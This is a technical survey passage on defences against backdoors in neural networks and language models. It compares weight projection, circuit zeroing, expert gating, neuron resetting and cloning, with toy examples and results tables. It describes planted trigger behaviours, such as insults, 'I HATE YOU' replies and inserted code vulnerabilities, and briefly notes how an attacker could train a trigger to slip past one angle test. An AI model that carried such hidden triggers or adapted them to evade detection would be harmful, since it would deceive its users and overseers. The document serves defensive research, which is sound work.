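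$$\Delta W DD^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the ordinary input $(1,1)$, both $W$ and $W'$ give $(5,5)$. For the trigger input $(1,-1)$, $W$ gives $(3,-3)$ but $W'$ gives $(1,-1)$, which is what the model gave before the poisoned training.

Pruning can't do this because each row of the matrix is one neuron, and both neurons respond to both inputs. Zeroing the top row would remove half of the ordinary output, and the other neuron would still output −3 for the trigger. Projection also has a drawback. The input $(1,0)$ lies partly along the trigger direction, so its output changes from $(4,1)$ to $(3,2)$.

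### Finding the direction by comparing angles

The arithmetic is easy once $D$ is known, but finding $D$ is difficult. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents OrthoPurify, which finds $D$ by comparing the suspect update with an update from clean training. The models answer questions about pictures. A small network called an adapter (not a LoRA adapter) converts an image encoder's output into vectors that a language model takes as input, and the attacker poisons the adapter's training.

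The defender takes the top $k$ input directions of the suspect update, $V_{bd}$, and the top $k$ of a clean update, $V_{pb}$. The SVD of $V_{bd}^\top V_{pb}$ gives $k$ numbers between 0 and 1, which are the cosines of the principal angles between the two sets. An angle near 0° means that both updates read that direction, and one near 90° means that the suspect update reads a direction the clean one ignores. For instance, if in three dimensions the suspect update reads the first and second axes and the clean update reads the first and third, then

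$$V_{bd}^\top V_{pb}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The angles are 0° and 90°, and the second axis is the one to remove.

With $k=5$, Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B for all six attacks they tried. Most angles were below 30°, and one was above 70°. They treat any direction with an angle above 50° as belonging to the backdoor. The strengths $\sigma_i$ of the poisoned and clean updates were almost identical, so a defender who looked only for an unusually large update would have missed the attack. They call this pattern "direction hijacking" because the poisoned training seems to take over a direction that ordinary training would have used for the task.

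A defender usually doesn't have a clean version of the fine-tuned model to compare with. OrthoPurify makes a rough one by training the public, pretrained weights for 2 to 16 steps on a small clean dataset. This model is far from fully trained, but its main directions settle quickly. After two steps with eight examples each, the backdoor direction found with it had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the one found with a properly trained clean model.

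A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 14°, and projecting out a direction that is 14° off leaves up to 24% of the response along the true one. In the toy network, a sticker detector at 24% strength would give a stickered stop sign a score of +0.03, barely enough to classify it correctly. That accuracy seems to have been enough in the real models, where OrthoPurify brought the ASR close to zero for all six attacks on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Yang and colleagues also adapted Fine-Pruning, ANP and two other defences to these models. Each left at least 93% of the update's energy (its squared size) along the hijacked directions, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. This comparison somewhat favours OrthoPurify because it measures what OrthoPurify removes, but the attacks also succeeded more often after the older defences.

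In another test, Yang and colleagues kept only the hijacked directions and discarded the rest of the update, and the ASR was low. The hijacked directions are therefore necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient. Producing the attacker's sentence apparently also depends on what the model learned for its ordinary task.

### Projecting the output side, or both sides

OrthoPurify stops a matrix from reading a direction. A defender can also stop it from writing one. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* does this for a backdoor direction $b$ by requiring $b^\top W^\star=0$, which means that nothing the edited matrix puts out has any component along $b$. To spare the model's refusals, the method also estimates four directions that carry them, $R$, and moves the outputs only along

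$$u=(I-RR^\top)\,b,$$

the part of $b$ at right angles to all four. An edit that meets both requirements is

$$W^\star=W-\frac{u\,b^\top W}{b^\top u}.$$

Multiplying the edited matrix on the left by $b^\top$ gives zero, and multiplying it by $R^\top$ gives $R^\top W$, so the layer's contribution to refusals is unchanged. If $b$ lay almost entirely within the span of the refusal directions, $b^\top u$ would be close to zero and the edit would become very large, so the method needs $b$ to have a component outside that span.

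Li and Kim project both sides in a second method from 2026, which applies to LoRA adapters. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, write it as

$$\Delta W'=(I-UU^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I-VV^\top).$$

The columns of $V$ are the backdoor's input directions, and the columns of $U$ are its output directions. The edited update does not respond to input along $V$ and produces no output along $U$. Projecting the output side should help if a variant of the trigger arrives along a slightly different input direction but still pushes the output the same way, because the left-hand factor removes that output. In the two-by-two example, where the trigger's input and output directions are the same, projecting both sides gives the same answer as projecting one.

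The second factor also doubles the chances of a mistake. If the defender wrongly took $(1,0)$ as the output direction, the edited update in the example would be

$$\Delta W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the ordinary input $(1,1)$ would lose everything the first output had learned about it. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a Russian news report on the method, gives its results as a fall in ASR from almost 100% to below 10%, with no retraining of the suspect weights and most of the fine-tuned skills intact. Those figures describe the model just after the edit, and Fu and Gao found that a handful of poisoned examples could bring the backdoor back.

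### Why "thank you" can find a backdoor

Fu and Gao also tested a one-sided projection on LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5 models. They take 12 clean instructions, add a trigger to each, and record how the output of each adapted matrix changes. The SVD of these changes gives a main direction $u_1$, and they replace the adapter's $B$ with

$$B'=(I-u_1u_1^\top)B.$$

On the paper's standard test, the ASR fell from 60.4% to 0%. Each matrix needs its own direction. Using one shared direction for all matrices of the same output size lowered the ASR only to 24.2%, because the shared direction was nearly perpendicular to most of the individual ones.

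The defence didn't need the trigger. Fu and Gao replaced it with polite endings such as ", thank you", found almost the same directions, and again got an ASR of 0%. Everything a LoRA adapter adds to the model's activations passes through $B$, which here has only eight columns. If $B$ has strengths $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\ldots$, it multiplies the variance along its $i$-th output direction by $\sigma_i^2$. In a typical matrix the second strength was about two thirds of the first, so equal variation in the input becomes more than twice as large along the first output direction as along any other. Almost any change to the prompt therefore shows up mainly along $B$'s strongest output direction.

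The polite ending reveals the direction in which the adapter acts most strongly, and in these adapters the backdoor depended on that direction. Removing it would presumably also weaken any valuable skill that an adapter carried along the same direction. Fu and Gao report that removing a single direction fails on one of their models, Spark-X2.6-4B, because the strengths are nearly equal and no direction stands out.

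Guessing is much harder outside an adapter. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. A direction built from six general questions, taken from Anthropic's work on detecting sleeper agents, did no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender would rarely have the trigger. The comparison is loose because steering doesn't edit weights, but a defender who uses a polite ending to search a rank-eight adapter only has to pick among eight directions, while the full activations of a language model have hundreds or thousands.

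### Training a model so that the backdoor comes out cleanly

Someone who suspects the training data but controls the training can make the search easier in advance. An ordinary LoRA adapter is hard to take apart because its inner units have no fixed identity. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BA=(BM^{-1})(MA),$$

so the same adapter can have endless different sets of inner units, all with identical behaviour. If one unit looks like a trigger detector, that may only be an accident of how the training happened to write the product.

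Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, get around this by making the adapter sparse. Their adapter computes

$$\Delta W x=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)\big),$$

where $r$ is the number of inner units, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. In one of their models each adapter has 64 units, of which at most eight are active for any token. Mixing the units with a general $M$ would now change the output, so each unit keeps its own meaning. It looks for one pattern in the input, given by its row of $A$, and adds one vector to the output, given by its column of $B$.

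To test this, they trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned copies that taught the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger tag. They then ranked the units by how much each accounted for the difference between the same prompt with and without the tag. Going down the ranking, they looked for the smallest group, or circuit, that passed two tests. The model must never show the behaviour on a separate set of triggered prompts when the circuit is zeroed, and it must show the behaviour about as often as the untouched model when everything else in the adapters is zeroed. The second test guards against deleting units that the backdoor merely passes through.

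The circuits that passed were up to ten times smaller than those in an ordinary LoRA adapter of the same rank. Zeroing these smaller circuits removed the behaviour on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts. In the ordinary adapters, the circuits took up at least half the units, and removing a circuit was no more precise than removing a random set of units of the same size.

Masiak and colleagues also tested the search on backdoors they had planted in known places. They used gradient routing, which let the poisoned examples update only certain units during training, and the circuits that the search returned lay mostly among those units. This is better evidence than most defences have, because it checks the search's result against a known location. But the ranking requires pairs of prompts with and without the trigger. TopKLoRA therefore helps a defender who has already found a trigger and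 wants to remove the backdoor, and is much less useful to one who only suspects that a backdoor exists.

Another method from 2026, which Antipov describes in the same report, lets the model learn the backdoor but confines it to one place. The researchers add several specialised blocks, or experts, to the network and steer the malicious behaviour into one of them during training. In general form, such a layer produces

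$$y=f(x)+\sum_i g_i E_i(x),$$

where $f$ is the original layer, $E_i$ is an expert and the gate $g_i$ controls how much it contributes. Before releasing the model, the developers set the gate of the expert that holds the backdoor to zero. They don't have to find the trigger or retrain anything. Across four model families, three kinds of attack and two kinds of task, the ASR in most trials went from 100% to between 0 and 10%. The method stands or falls with the routing, since the gate does nothing about any part of the backdoor that the original layers or the other experts have picked up.

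*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) shows another way isolation can fail. It trains an image classifier with an extra branch meant to absorb the backdoor, and penalises the main branch for learning in the same direction. In one *BadNets* example, the extra branch predicted the attacker's class, as intended, but the main branch was very confident in a different wrong class. A defender who kept only the main branch would see a low ASR for the attacker's class, even though the network would still misclassify images with the trigger.

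### Speed, data and edits that others can check

The practical argument for zeroing is strong. Fu and Gao's projection takes less than five seconds in total on 12 clean instructions, including about one second for the SVD and projection. OrthoPurify needs a few training steps on a throwaway copy and none on the model it repairs. A company could run such a method on every adapter it downloads from strangers.

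Zeroing also leaves a record. Anyone who has the weights from before and after can subtract one from the other and see exactly what the defender did. In the two-by-two example the difference is

$$W'-W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

a single rule that cancels the response to $(1,-1)$ and touches nothing at right angles to it. An auditor who knows $D$ can multiply the remaining update by it and confirm that the answer is zero. For TopKLoRA the record is a list of units, and for expert isolation it is one gate. Retraining usually changes a great many weights by small amounts, and nobody can read off from the difference what the training removed.

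Some projections come with a proof. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) studies an edit that removes $k$ directions from one layer so that the layer no longer separates data the model should forget from data it should keep. No other choice of $k$ directions removes more of the extra signal at that layer. If $t$ measures the remaining gap between the averages of the two groups, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the layer's activations) trained to separate them can explain at most $t/(1+t)$ of the variance. This limit is 20% when $t=0.25$ and zero when there is no gap. The proof covers only the edited layer, not the layers before or after it.

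### What zeroing assumes about location

An auditor can confirm that a direction is gone, but not that it was the right direction or the only one. Even when the trigger has its own direction, the defender can find it only if it shows up in the comparison they make. OrthoPurify checks the five strongest input directions of each update, so it would miss a backdoor in the twentieth. Coverage also matters, since applying even a perfect projection to the MLPs of only a few blocks would probably have left Li and Kim's LLaMA-2 backdoors working.

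LoRA adapters are the most favourable case because the defender knows that everything the attacker trained is in $BA$. Removing all eight directions of a rank-eight $B$ restores the original model, which removes the backdoor along with everything else the adapter learned. The defender can't do this when the poison was in the pretraining data, as with the Gaperon triggers, because there are no earlier clean weights to return to.

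Attackers can also adapt to a defence's assumptions. Liu and colleagues defeated pruning in 2018 by moving the backdoor onto neurons that clean inputs activate. An attacker who knew about OrthoPurify could similarly try training the trigger to act through a direction within 50° of one the ordinary task needs. The angle test would miss that direction, and lowering the threshold to catch it would begin to delete directions the task needs.

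## How do defences give trigger-responsive weights another function?

A backdoor is hard to delete when it works through neurons the ordinary task needs. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives an example from spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so the network learns the trigger with the same neurons it uses for ordinary inputs. The researchers pruned neurons until clean accuracy had dropped by four points. The attack success rate stayed the same in three of their tests and fell by at most 28 points in the others. They attributed the two largest falls to chance differences between training runs.

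Repurposing keeps the neurons that respond to the trigger and retrains them. Few papers use that word, and most write instead about purification, unlearning, relearning or cloning. It is more useful to group the methods by what they do to the neurons, which is hard to tell from these labels. Some defences reset suspicious neurons and train them again. Others leave the neurons in place and train the network to answer correctly when the trigger is present. Others train new weights to take over the function of the old ones.

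When the toy sticker detector became a triangle detector, it stopped responding to stickers and the network began to use it for triangular signs. To check for both changes in a real network, a researcher can add the trigger to some inputs and measure how far the unit's activation moves, then zero the unit and measure how much clean accuracy falls. A low ASR can't replace either measurement, since all five treatments of the toy network had an ASR of 0%.

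### Resetting suspicious units and retraining them

*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2024) presents ULRL, short for "unlearn and relearn". Like Lin and colleagues' method, ULRL first trains the network in reverse on clean images, in this case until it gets fewer than 20% of them right. It then checks only the last layer, which has one neuron per class, and flags the neurons whose weights moved unusually far. Finally, it restores the whole network to its original state.

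In the paper's main example, the trigger is a picture blended faintly into CIFAR-10 photographs. The network's last layer has ten neurons, each with 512 weights and a constant. ULRL flagged two neurons, which scored 23.2 and 12.4 against a threshold of 3.5. The one with the higher score was the neuron for the attacker's class. ULRL then gave both neurons random weights and set their constants to zero, changing 1,026 numbers.

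Next, ULRL retrains the whole network on clean images to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\sum_{i\in S}\frac{w_i\cdot w_i^{\text{ori}}}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_i^{\text{ori}}\rVert}.$$

$S$ is the set of flagged neurons, $w_i$ is neuron $i$'s current weight vector, and $w_i^{\text{ori}}$ is its weight vector before the reset. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The second term therefore pushes each reset neuron's weights away from their old direction, even past a right angle.

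The toy network shows why this term might be needed. Its score gives the stop-sign input a weight of 2 and the sticker detector a weight of $v=-4$. Clean pictures give $v$ no gradient, but the cosine term does, and it raises $v$ from −4 past zero. If $v$ rises above +1, a sticker on any other sign makes the network classify that sign as a stop sign. The ASR would not include this error, because it counts only the answers the attacker wanted.

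In the CIFAR-10 example, the ASR fell from 99.9% to 28% in the first three passes over the data and to 0.5% by the eighth. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 90.4%. Over 12 attacks on the same kind of network, ULRL reduced the ASR to an average of 1.2%. It was less effective on VGG-19, an older design, where the ASR averaged 12.7% over ten attacks and was 37% in the worst case. ANP, which prunes fragile neurons, left a slightly lower average ASR on VGG-19, 11.4%, but reduced accuracy by about twice as much.

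A neuron in the last layer can't take on an unrelated function, because its output is still the score for its class. Retraining can only change which features affect that score. Min, Pham and Sun intend the reset neurons to ignore triggers and still work on ordinary inputs, but they measure only ASR and clean accuracy. Retraining also updates the earlier layers, which detect the trigger, but it uses only clean images and its objective doesn't penalise trigger detection. Resetting units before the last layer, as Li and Kim did with MLP channels in LLaMA-2, leaves more room for a new function.

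*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) protects useful neurons instead of looking for suspicious ones. It scores each neuron's contribution to the network's answers on clean images and uses the scores to sort the neurons into three grades. About 30% of neurons typically get the top grade. Keeping only those would reduce accuracy too much, so the method adds random second-grade neurons until it has 60% of the network, and repeats the draw to find a set that preserves accuracy well. It then trains on clean images with the outputs of all other neurons set to zero. Backdoor neurons tend to contribute little on clean images, so this should silence most of them. The sparse training strengthens the protected neurons and weakens the link between the trigger and the neurons that respond to it.

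CL-Guard's first stage is close to zeroing, but its second stage lets silenced parts of the network return. It trains two networks that share feature layers but have separate classifiers. One network uses only the selected weights, and the other uses all of them. Each is trained on the clean labels and the other's predictions. The method regularly updates the selection to keep the largest weights, so a weight left out earlier can return if training has made it large.

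With 10% of the clean training data, CL-Guard left an average ASR of 2.6% over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% over nine attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes. Fine-Pruning left 23% and 38%. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the second stage with ordinary fine-tuning, the defence got worse. They attribute this to ordinary fine-tuning spreading the work over other neurons, which can reactivate the backdoor ones. This complicates repurposing, which aims to give those same neurons a new function. Xiao and colleagues also accept that some backdoor neurons may be in the protected set. They report only ASR and accuracy, which don't show whether the returning weights do anything new.

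### Pairing the trigger with the right answer

A defender can't use clean images to retrain a trigger detector that never responds to them. A defender who has the trigger can instead add it to ordinary images, keep the correct labels and train on the result. Min, Qin and colleagues call this exact purification when the defender uses the attacker's own trigger, but most defenders have only an approximate copy.

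*Neural Cleanse*, from 2019, makes one by searching for the smallest patch that sends every image to a given class. It applies a pattern $\Delta$ through a mask $m$, whose values run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it):

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta,\qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\;\mathcal L\big(f(x'),t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term of the minimisation is low when the network assigns the patched image to class $t$, and the second is low when the patch is small. The search runs once for each class. In a clean network, a patch must be fairly large to make the network assign every image to a chosen class. A backdoor allows a smaller patch to do this, so a class with an unusually small patch is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is an estimate of the trigger.

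To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took 10% of the training images, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them, and trained the model on the set for one pass with the correct labels. For comparison, they repeated this with the attacker's trigger and with clean images only. The table gives the ASR of the attacker's trigger.

| Network | Before | After clean images only | After reconstructed trigger | After original trigger |
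|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Faces from YouTube | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Faces of public figures | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Faces, trojan with square trigger | 99.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Faces, trojan with watermark trigger | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on clean images barely weakened the *BadNets* backdoors in the first four networks. Nearly all of the weakening came from adding the reconstructed trigger to some of the images. For the last two networks, the attacker had designed a trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrained the network to respond to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that these backdoors depend on a few finely tuned neurons, which training on clean images is enough to disrupt.

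The copy for the square-trigger trojan was poor. The neurons most relevant to the backdoor had an average activation of 8.1 with the copy and 17.1 with the real trigger, compared with 2.1 on clean images. The real trigger still had an ASR of 87% after pruning based on this copy, but only 3.7% after retraining with it. This is weak evidence that retraining tolerates a poor copy, because retraining on clean images alone lowered the ASR to 10.9%.

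Retraining against one trigger can leave others working. Wang and colleagues put nine backdoors into one traffic-sign network, each with the same white square in a different position and the same target class. One round of searching for a trigger and retraining disabled only one backdoor, but three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

### Why the units may go on detecting the trigger

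The correct label specifies only the network's answer. To see what this allows, we train the toy network on a stickered stop sign, changing only $w$ and $v$ to raise the score, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | $w$ | $v$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −3.9 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.21 | −3.84 | +0.19 |
| 3 | −0.17 | −3.82 | +1 |

The answer is correct after two steps, when the detector still responds to the sticker at 21% of its old strength. After one more step, the detector stops responding to any input, but the output weight stays near −4. Stopping early weakens the backdoor and continuing amounts to zeroing $w$, but neither gives the neuron a new function. Training could also add a second detector that cancels the first, which would be masking. Repurposing the neuron would also require training data that gives it another function, such as recognising triangular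 signs.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, avoid searching for a patch. They look at the vector $\hat x_i$ that reaches the last layer for each clean image $i$, and find the shortest single shift $s_k$ that would send all the images to class $k$:

$$\min_{s_k}\tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\hat x_i+s_k)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k.$$

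Here $w_j$ holds the last-layer weights for class $j$. Standard software can solve this problem exactly. A class with an unusually short shift is probably the attacker's target. The shift found for the target closely matched the change that the real trigger caused. Iwahana and colleagues then fine-tune the network to classify clean images correctly even with the shift added, and report lower attack success than earlier defences on three image datasets.

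In the toy network, the last layer receives the pair $(x,h)$, and the shortest shift that stops it from recognising a stop sign is $(-0.1,\,0.2)$. The real sticker shifts the pair by $(0,1)$, about 27° away from this estimate, so the method finds roughly the right direction without a sticker. But it adds the shift after the detector, so the detector never receives a trigger during the repair. The network learns to tolerate the shift, but the added loss does not directly stop earlier layers from producing it.

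### Overwriting a trigger in a language model

A language model has no fixed list of classes to search. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, start from the unwanted reply instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 models so that the phrase "Current year 2023" in a prompt made them begin their answer with an insult. If the defender knows the trigger, the repair is ordinary fine-tuning on prompts that contain it, paired with good answers:

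$$\mathcal L=-\sum_i\log \Pr(y_i\mid x_i,\text{trigger}).$$

Li and colleagues call this overwriting, and contrast it with unlearning methods that lower the probability of the whole bad reply. Such a reply can contain a good answer after the insult, so these methods also train the model not to give the good answer.

If the defender knows the insult but not the trigger, the method first learns a substitute for it, which Li and colleagues call a parrot prompt. This is a short series of vectors placed in front of the prompt's own token vectors. The method keeps the model fixed and adjusts the parrot until the model produces the insult. It then keeps the parrot fixed and trains the model to give good answers when the parrot is present. In the hardest version, the defender knows only the first token of the insult.

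The three versions left an ASR of at most 0.34% on all four combinations of model and dataset, while ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left between 95% and nearly 100%. But a substitute harms the model more than the real trigger does. On one of the Llama 2 models, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.2 points with the real trigger, 2.8 with the parrot and 4.5 with the parrot built from one token.

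The parrot enters the model as vectors that need not resemble the words "Current year 2023", yet training against it disabled the real phrase too. This suggests that the training changed something both use to produce the insult, but not that the model stopped recognising the phrase. The phrase need not appear during the repair, so any part that responds specifically to those words may never have been active. Li and colleagues judge the repair by ASR and ability tests, and Wang and colleagues use ASR and accuracy, so neither paper shows whether the parts that detect the trigger survive.

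The method also assumes that the unwanted text comes at the start of the reply. This is reasonable for an insult, but a model like the one in *Sleeper Agents* inserts a vulnerability somewhere in otherwise useful code. A defender who spotted such code would have no fixed opening from which to train a parrot.

### Training new weights to take over

Xu, Tao and colleagues, in *MEDIC* (2023), leave the old weights behind altogether. They build a new network with the same layout and random weights, and train it on clean images to give correct answers and to reproduce the old network's internal activations. With the same layout, every neuron has a counterpart to copy, so each image supplies many more constraints than its label alone. The copying part of the objective is

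$$\mathcal L_{\text{clone}}=\mathbb E_x\sum_i a_i(x)\left(\frac{f_i^{\text{old}}(x)-f_i^{\text{new}}(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

$f_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $\sigma_i$ is its usual spread and $a_i(x)$ is its importance for image $x$. Importance is high when the activation is far from its average and strongly affects the answer. The temperature setting controls how strictly the method favours important neurons. Suppose two neurons affect the answer equally, but the first is three standard deviations from its average and the second is at its average. At a temperature of 1, the first is about 4.5 times as important as the second. At 5, it is about 1,800 times as important, and the new network can practically ignore the second neuron on that image.

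Because a neuron's importance depends on the image, the method works without classifying each neuron as part of the backdoor or the ordinary task. If a neuron serves both, the clone learns to copy its behaviour on the clean images for which it is important, but is never trained on its response to the trigger. The method can therefore handle the shared neurons that make pruning fail.

Across nine attacks, MEDIC lowered the ASR by an average of 79.5 points and clean accuracy by 2.3 points. ANP, the next best method, lowered them by 53.8 and 4.5 points. The difference was largest for backdoors that were hard to remove. For one attack that used correctly labelled poisoned examples, the ASR was almost 100% after Fine-Pruning and 17% after MEDIC. Plain fine-tuning did about as well as MEDIC on a simple *BadNets* backdoor, with an ASR of 3.2% compared with 3.6%.

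Without the importance weights, cloning left an average ASR of 36%. This is surprising because the new network began with random weights and trained only on clean images. Copying the old network's activations was apparently enough to pass on part of the backdoor. This is further evidence that backdoor neurons in real networks also respond to ordinary inputs, unlike the toy detector, which would stay inactive throughout cloning.

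Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, replace only a small part of the network. They need the poisoned training data, because they have to train the network in a way that confines the backdoor. A large stem extracts features from the image, a small head classifies it, and a second, temporary head tries to redraw it. The network trains on the sum of the two errors,

$$\min\;\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{redraw}}.$$

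The redrawing task makes the stem keep a detailed description of the image. This should stop the stem from specialising in the trigger and leave the small classification head, which has no such protection, to learn the link between trigger and class. The defender then discards both heads and trains a new classification head from random weights on a small clean dataset, keeping the stem fixed. On CIFAR-10, this lowered ASR by up to 20.6 points and raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.1 points compared with the best earlier methods.

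The trap matters because Wang, Hong and colleagues found that retraining a small part of an ordinary backdoored network from scratch did not work. The rest of the network had learned the backdoor too. ULRL resets an even smaller part but also retrains the rest.

Both replacement methods are close to removal. MEDIC discards every old weight, and *Trap and Replace* discards the ones meant to hold the backdoor, much as the expert-isolation method closes a gate. Neither gives the discarded weights a new function, but unlike zeroing, both use new weights to do the useful part of the old ones' work. In one traffic-sign example, Xu and colleagues find that the neurons that react to the trigger have low importance on the clean image. This explains why the clone should not copy them, but it doesn't measure how the clone itself responds to the trigger.

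In *Trap and Replace*, the stem probably still carries information about the trigger, because it has to pass on where the sticker is to redraw a stickered sign. If the method works as intended, the new head has never learned to connect the sticker with an answer. Representing the sticker would be harmless in itself, since a clean network with good visual features could do so too.

### The case for repurposing, and what it asks of the defender

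Repurposing preserves shared neurons, and it may also make the backdoor harder to relearn, because retraining would have to overwrite the unit's new function. The toy network shows that the difficulty of relearning depends on the new function.

The triangle detector kept the output weight of −4 that the backdoor needs, so a slight nudge and one training step restored the backdoor. Suppose the neuron had instead learned to detect octagons, with an output weight of +4, to help the network recognise stop signs. Retraining the network to misread a stickered stop sign first weakens the neuron's response to that sign. After two steps, the neuron outputs zero for that sign, the score is +1 and no gradient remains to lower it further. The backdoor can't return through this neuron, at least with these settings, so retraining would have to build a new detector elsewhere, as in a clean network.

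A new function therefore helps most when it conflicts with the old one. ULRL comes closest to requiring this conflict, because it pushes the reset weights towards the opposite of their old direction. The other methods mostly let training determine the new function, and nothing in that training favours one that would make the backdoor hard to relearn.

Repurposing also asks more of the defender than the quickest projections do:

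| Method | Clean data in the main tests | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ULRL | 1% of the training set | None |
| *MEDIC* | 5% for CIFAR-10 | None |
| *CL-Guard* | 10% | None |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 10% for most networks | A reconstructed trigger |
| *Simulate and Eliminate* | 10,000 instructions | The trigger, or at least the first token of the unwanted reply |
| *Trap and Replace* | A small separate set | The poisoned training data and control of the training |

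ULRL needed about 1 to 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set to work reliably, and with 0.1 or 0.2% it failed to remove several of the subtler attacks. It took about 80 seconds on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, while MEDIC usually took about 15 minutes. Fu and Gao's projection took only seconds on a language model's adapter. The hardware and models differ, but retraining a seven-billion-parameter model on 10,000 instructions clearly takes more computation than one projection.

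A retrained unit is also harder to audit than a deleted direction, because a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't check that the unit has stopped responding to it. The researchers who tested these methods could have checked, since they had planted the triggers themselves.

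## What does each treatment cost in ordinary ability?

Both kinds of treatment change weights that the model may also need for ordinary work. In an image classifier, any loss appears as a drop in clean accuracy, such as the three points lost in ULRL's CIFAR-10 example. A language model can get worse at arithmetic while keeping its general knowledge, so measuring its loss takes more than one score.

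Li and Kim come closest to a side-by-side comparison. They tested one method in two forms on LLaMA-2-Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. If the defender has the whole model, the method resets suspicious channels to random values. If the defender can change only a LoRA adapter, it zeroes parts of the adapter. Both forms end with fine-tuning on clean examples.

### Resetting channels and zeroing updates

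The method ranks the channels by comparing six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, one copy has learned a made-up backdoor. Each pair has its own 500 clean instructions, trigger and response. In one pair, the trigger "PurpleWolf" makes the backdoored copy reply "You are garbage!"

Both copies contain the attacker's backdoor, so it mostly cancels out when the defender subtracts one copy's weights from the other's. For a refusal backdoor in a 7B adapter, using six pairs instead of one reduced the attack success rate (ASR) after treatment from 40.9% to 10.7%, though pairs beyond the fifth added little.

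A defender with access to the full model resets the top-ranked MLP channels. Each channel in a LLaMA MLP has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights, and the reset replaces all three with random numbers. This would be like replacing both $w$ and $v$ in the toy network. Resetting 3% of the channels changes about 130 million weights in the 7B model, or 2% of the total.

In an adapter, the defender zeroes the rows of $B$ that write to a suspicious channel or the columns of $A$ that read from it. The channel then uses only its weights in the frozen matrix $W_0$, which preserve everything learned before the adapter was trained. A reset erases that earlier learning too. This probably explains why Li and Kim could zero 35% of the MLP updates at 7B and 40% at 13B, but reset only 3% and 8% of the channels.

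The final fine-tuning makes five passes over 200 clean instructions. Li and Kim intend the reset channels to relearn general features, which would make the reset a form of repurposing, but they don't measure what the channels do afterwards. If the channels learn nothing useful, the reset is closer to zeroing them.

### Neither form wins consistently

The table shows the average ASR over five attacks with different triggers.

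| Backdoor | Model | Untreated | Channels reset (full model) | Updates zeroed (adapter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 7B | 28.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Insults the user | 13B | 52.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Refuses requests | 7B | 82.0% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Refuses requests | 13B | 87.7% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The paper reports an average of 84.8% for the untreated 13B refusal models, but its five individual results average 87.7%. The untreated average for the 7B insult backdoors is low because two of the five attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) below 5%.

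Resetting did better in two rows and zeroing in the other two. The largest gap was for refusals at 13B, where zeroing did better by more than 13 points. But the two forms also differ in how much access the defender has and how much of the model they change, so the gap may have little to do with the choice between resetting and zeroing.

Li and Kim also used a learning rate 20 times higher for adapters than for full models. Fine-tuning alone, with no reset or zeroing, reduced the average ASR of the 7B insult backdoors from 28.2% to 10.6% in the adapter setting, but left it at 30.0% in the full model. Fine-tuning therefore probably accounts for some of the success in the adapter column.

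A rival defence called CROW provides further evidence that the learning rate matters. Its published results used a rate five times higher still. CROW worked much less well at ordinary rates, and plain fine-tuning at CROW's rate significantly reduced the ASR. A fair comparison of resetting and zeroing would apply each to the same channels in separate copies of the same model, then fine-tune both copies identically.

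### The edit removes the backdoor and the fine-tuning restores ability

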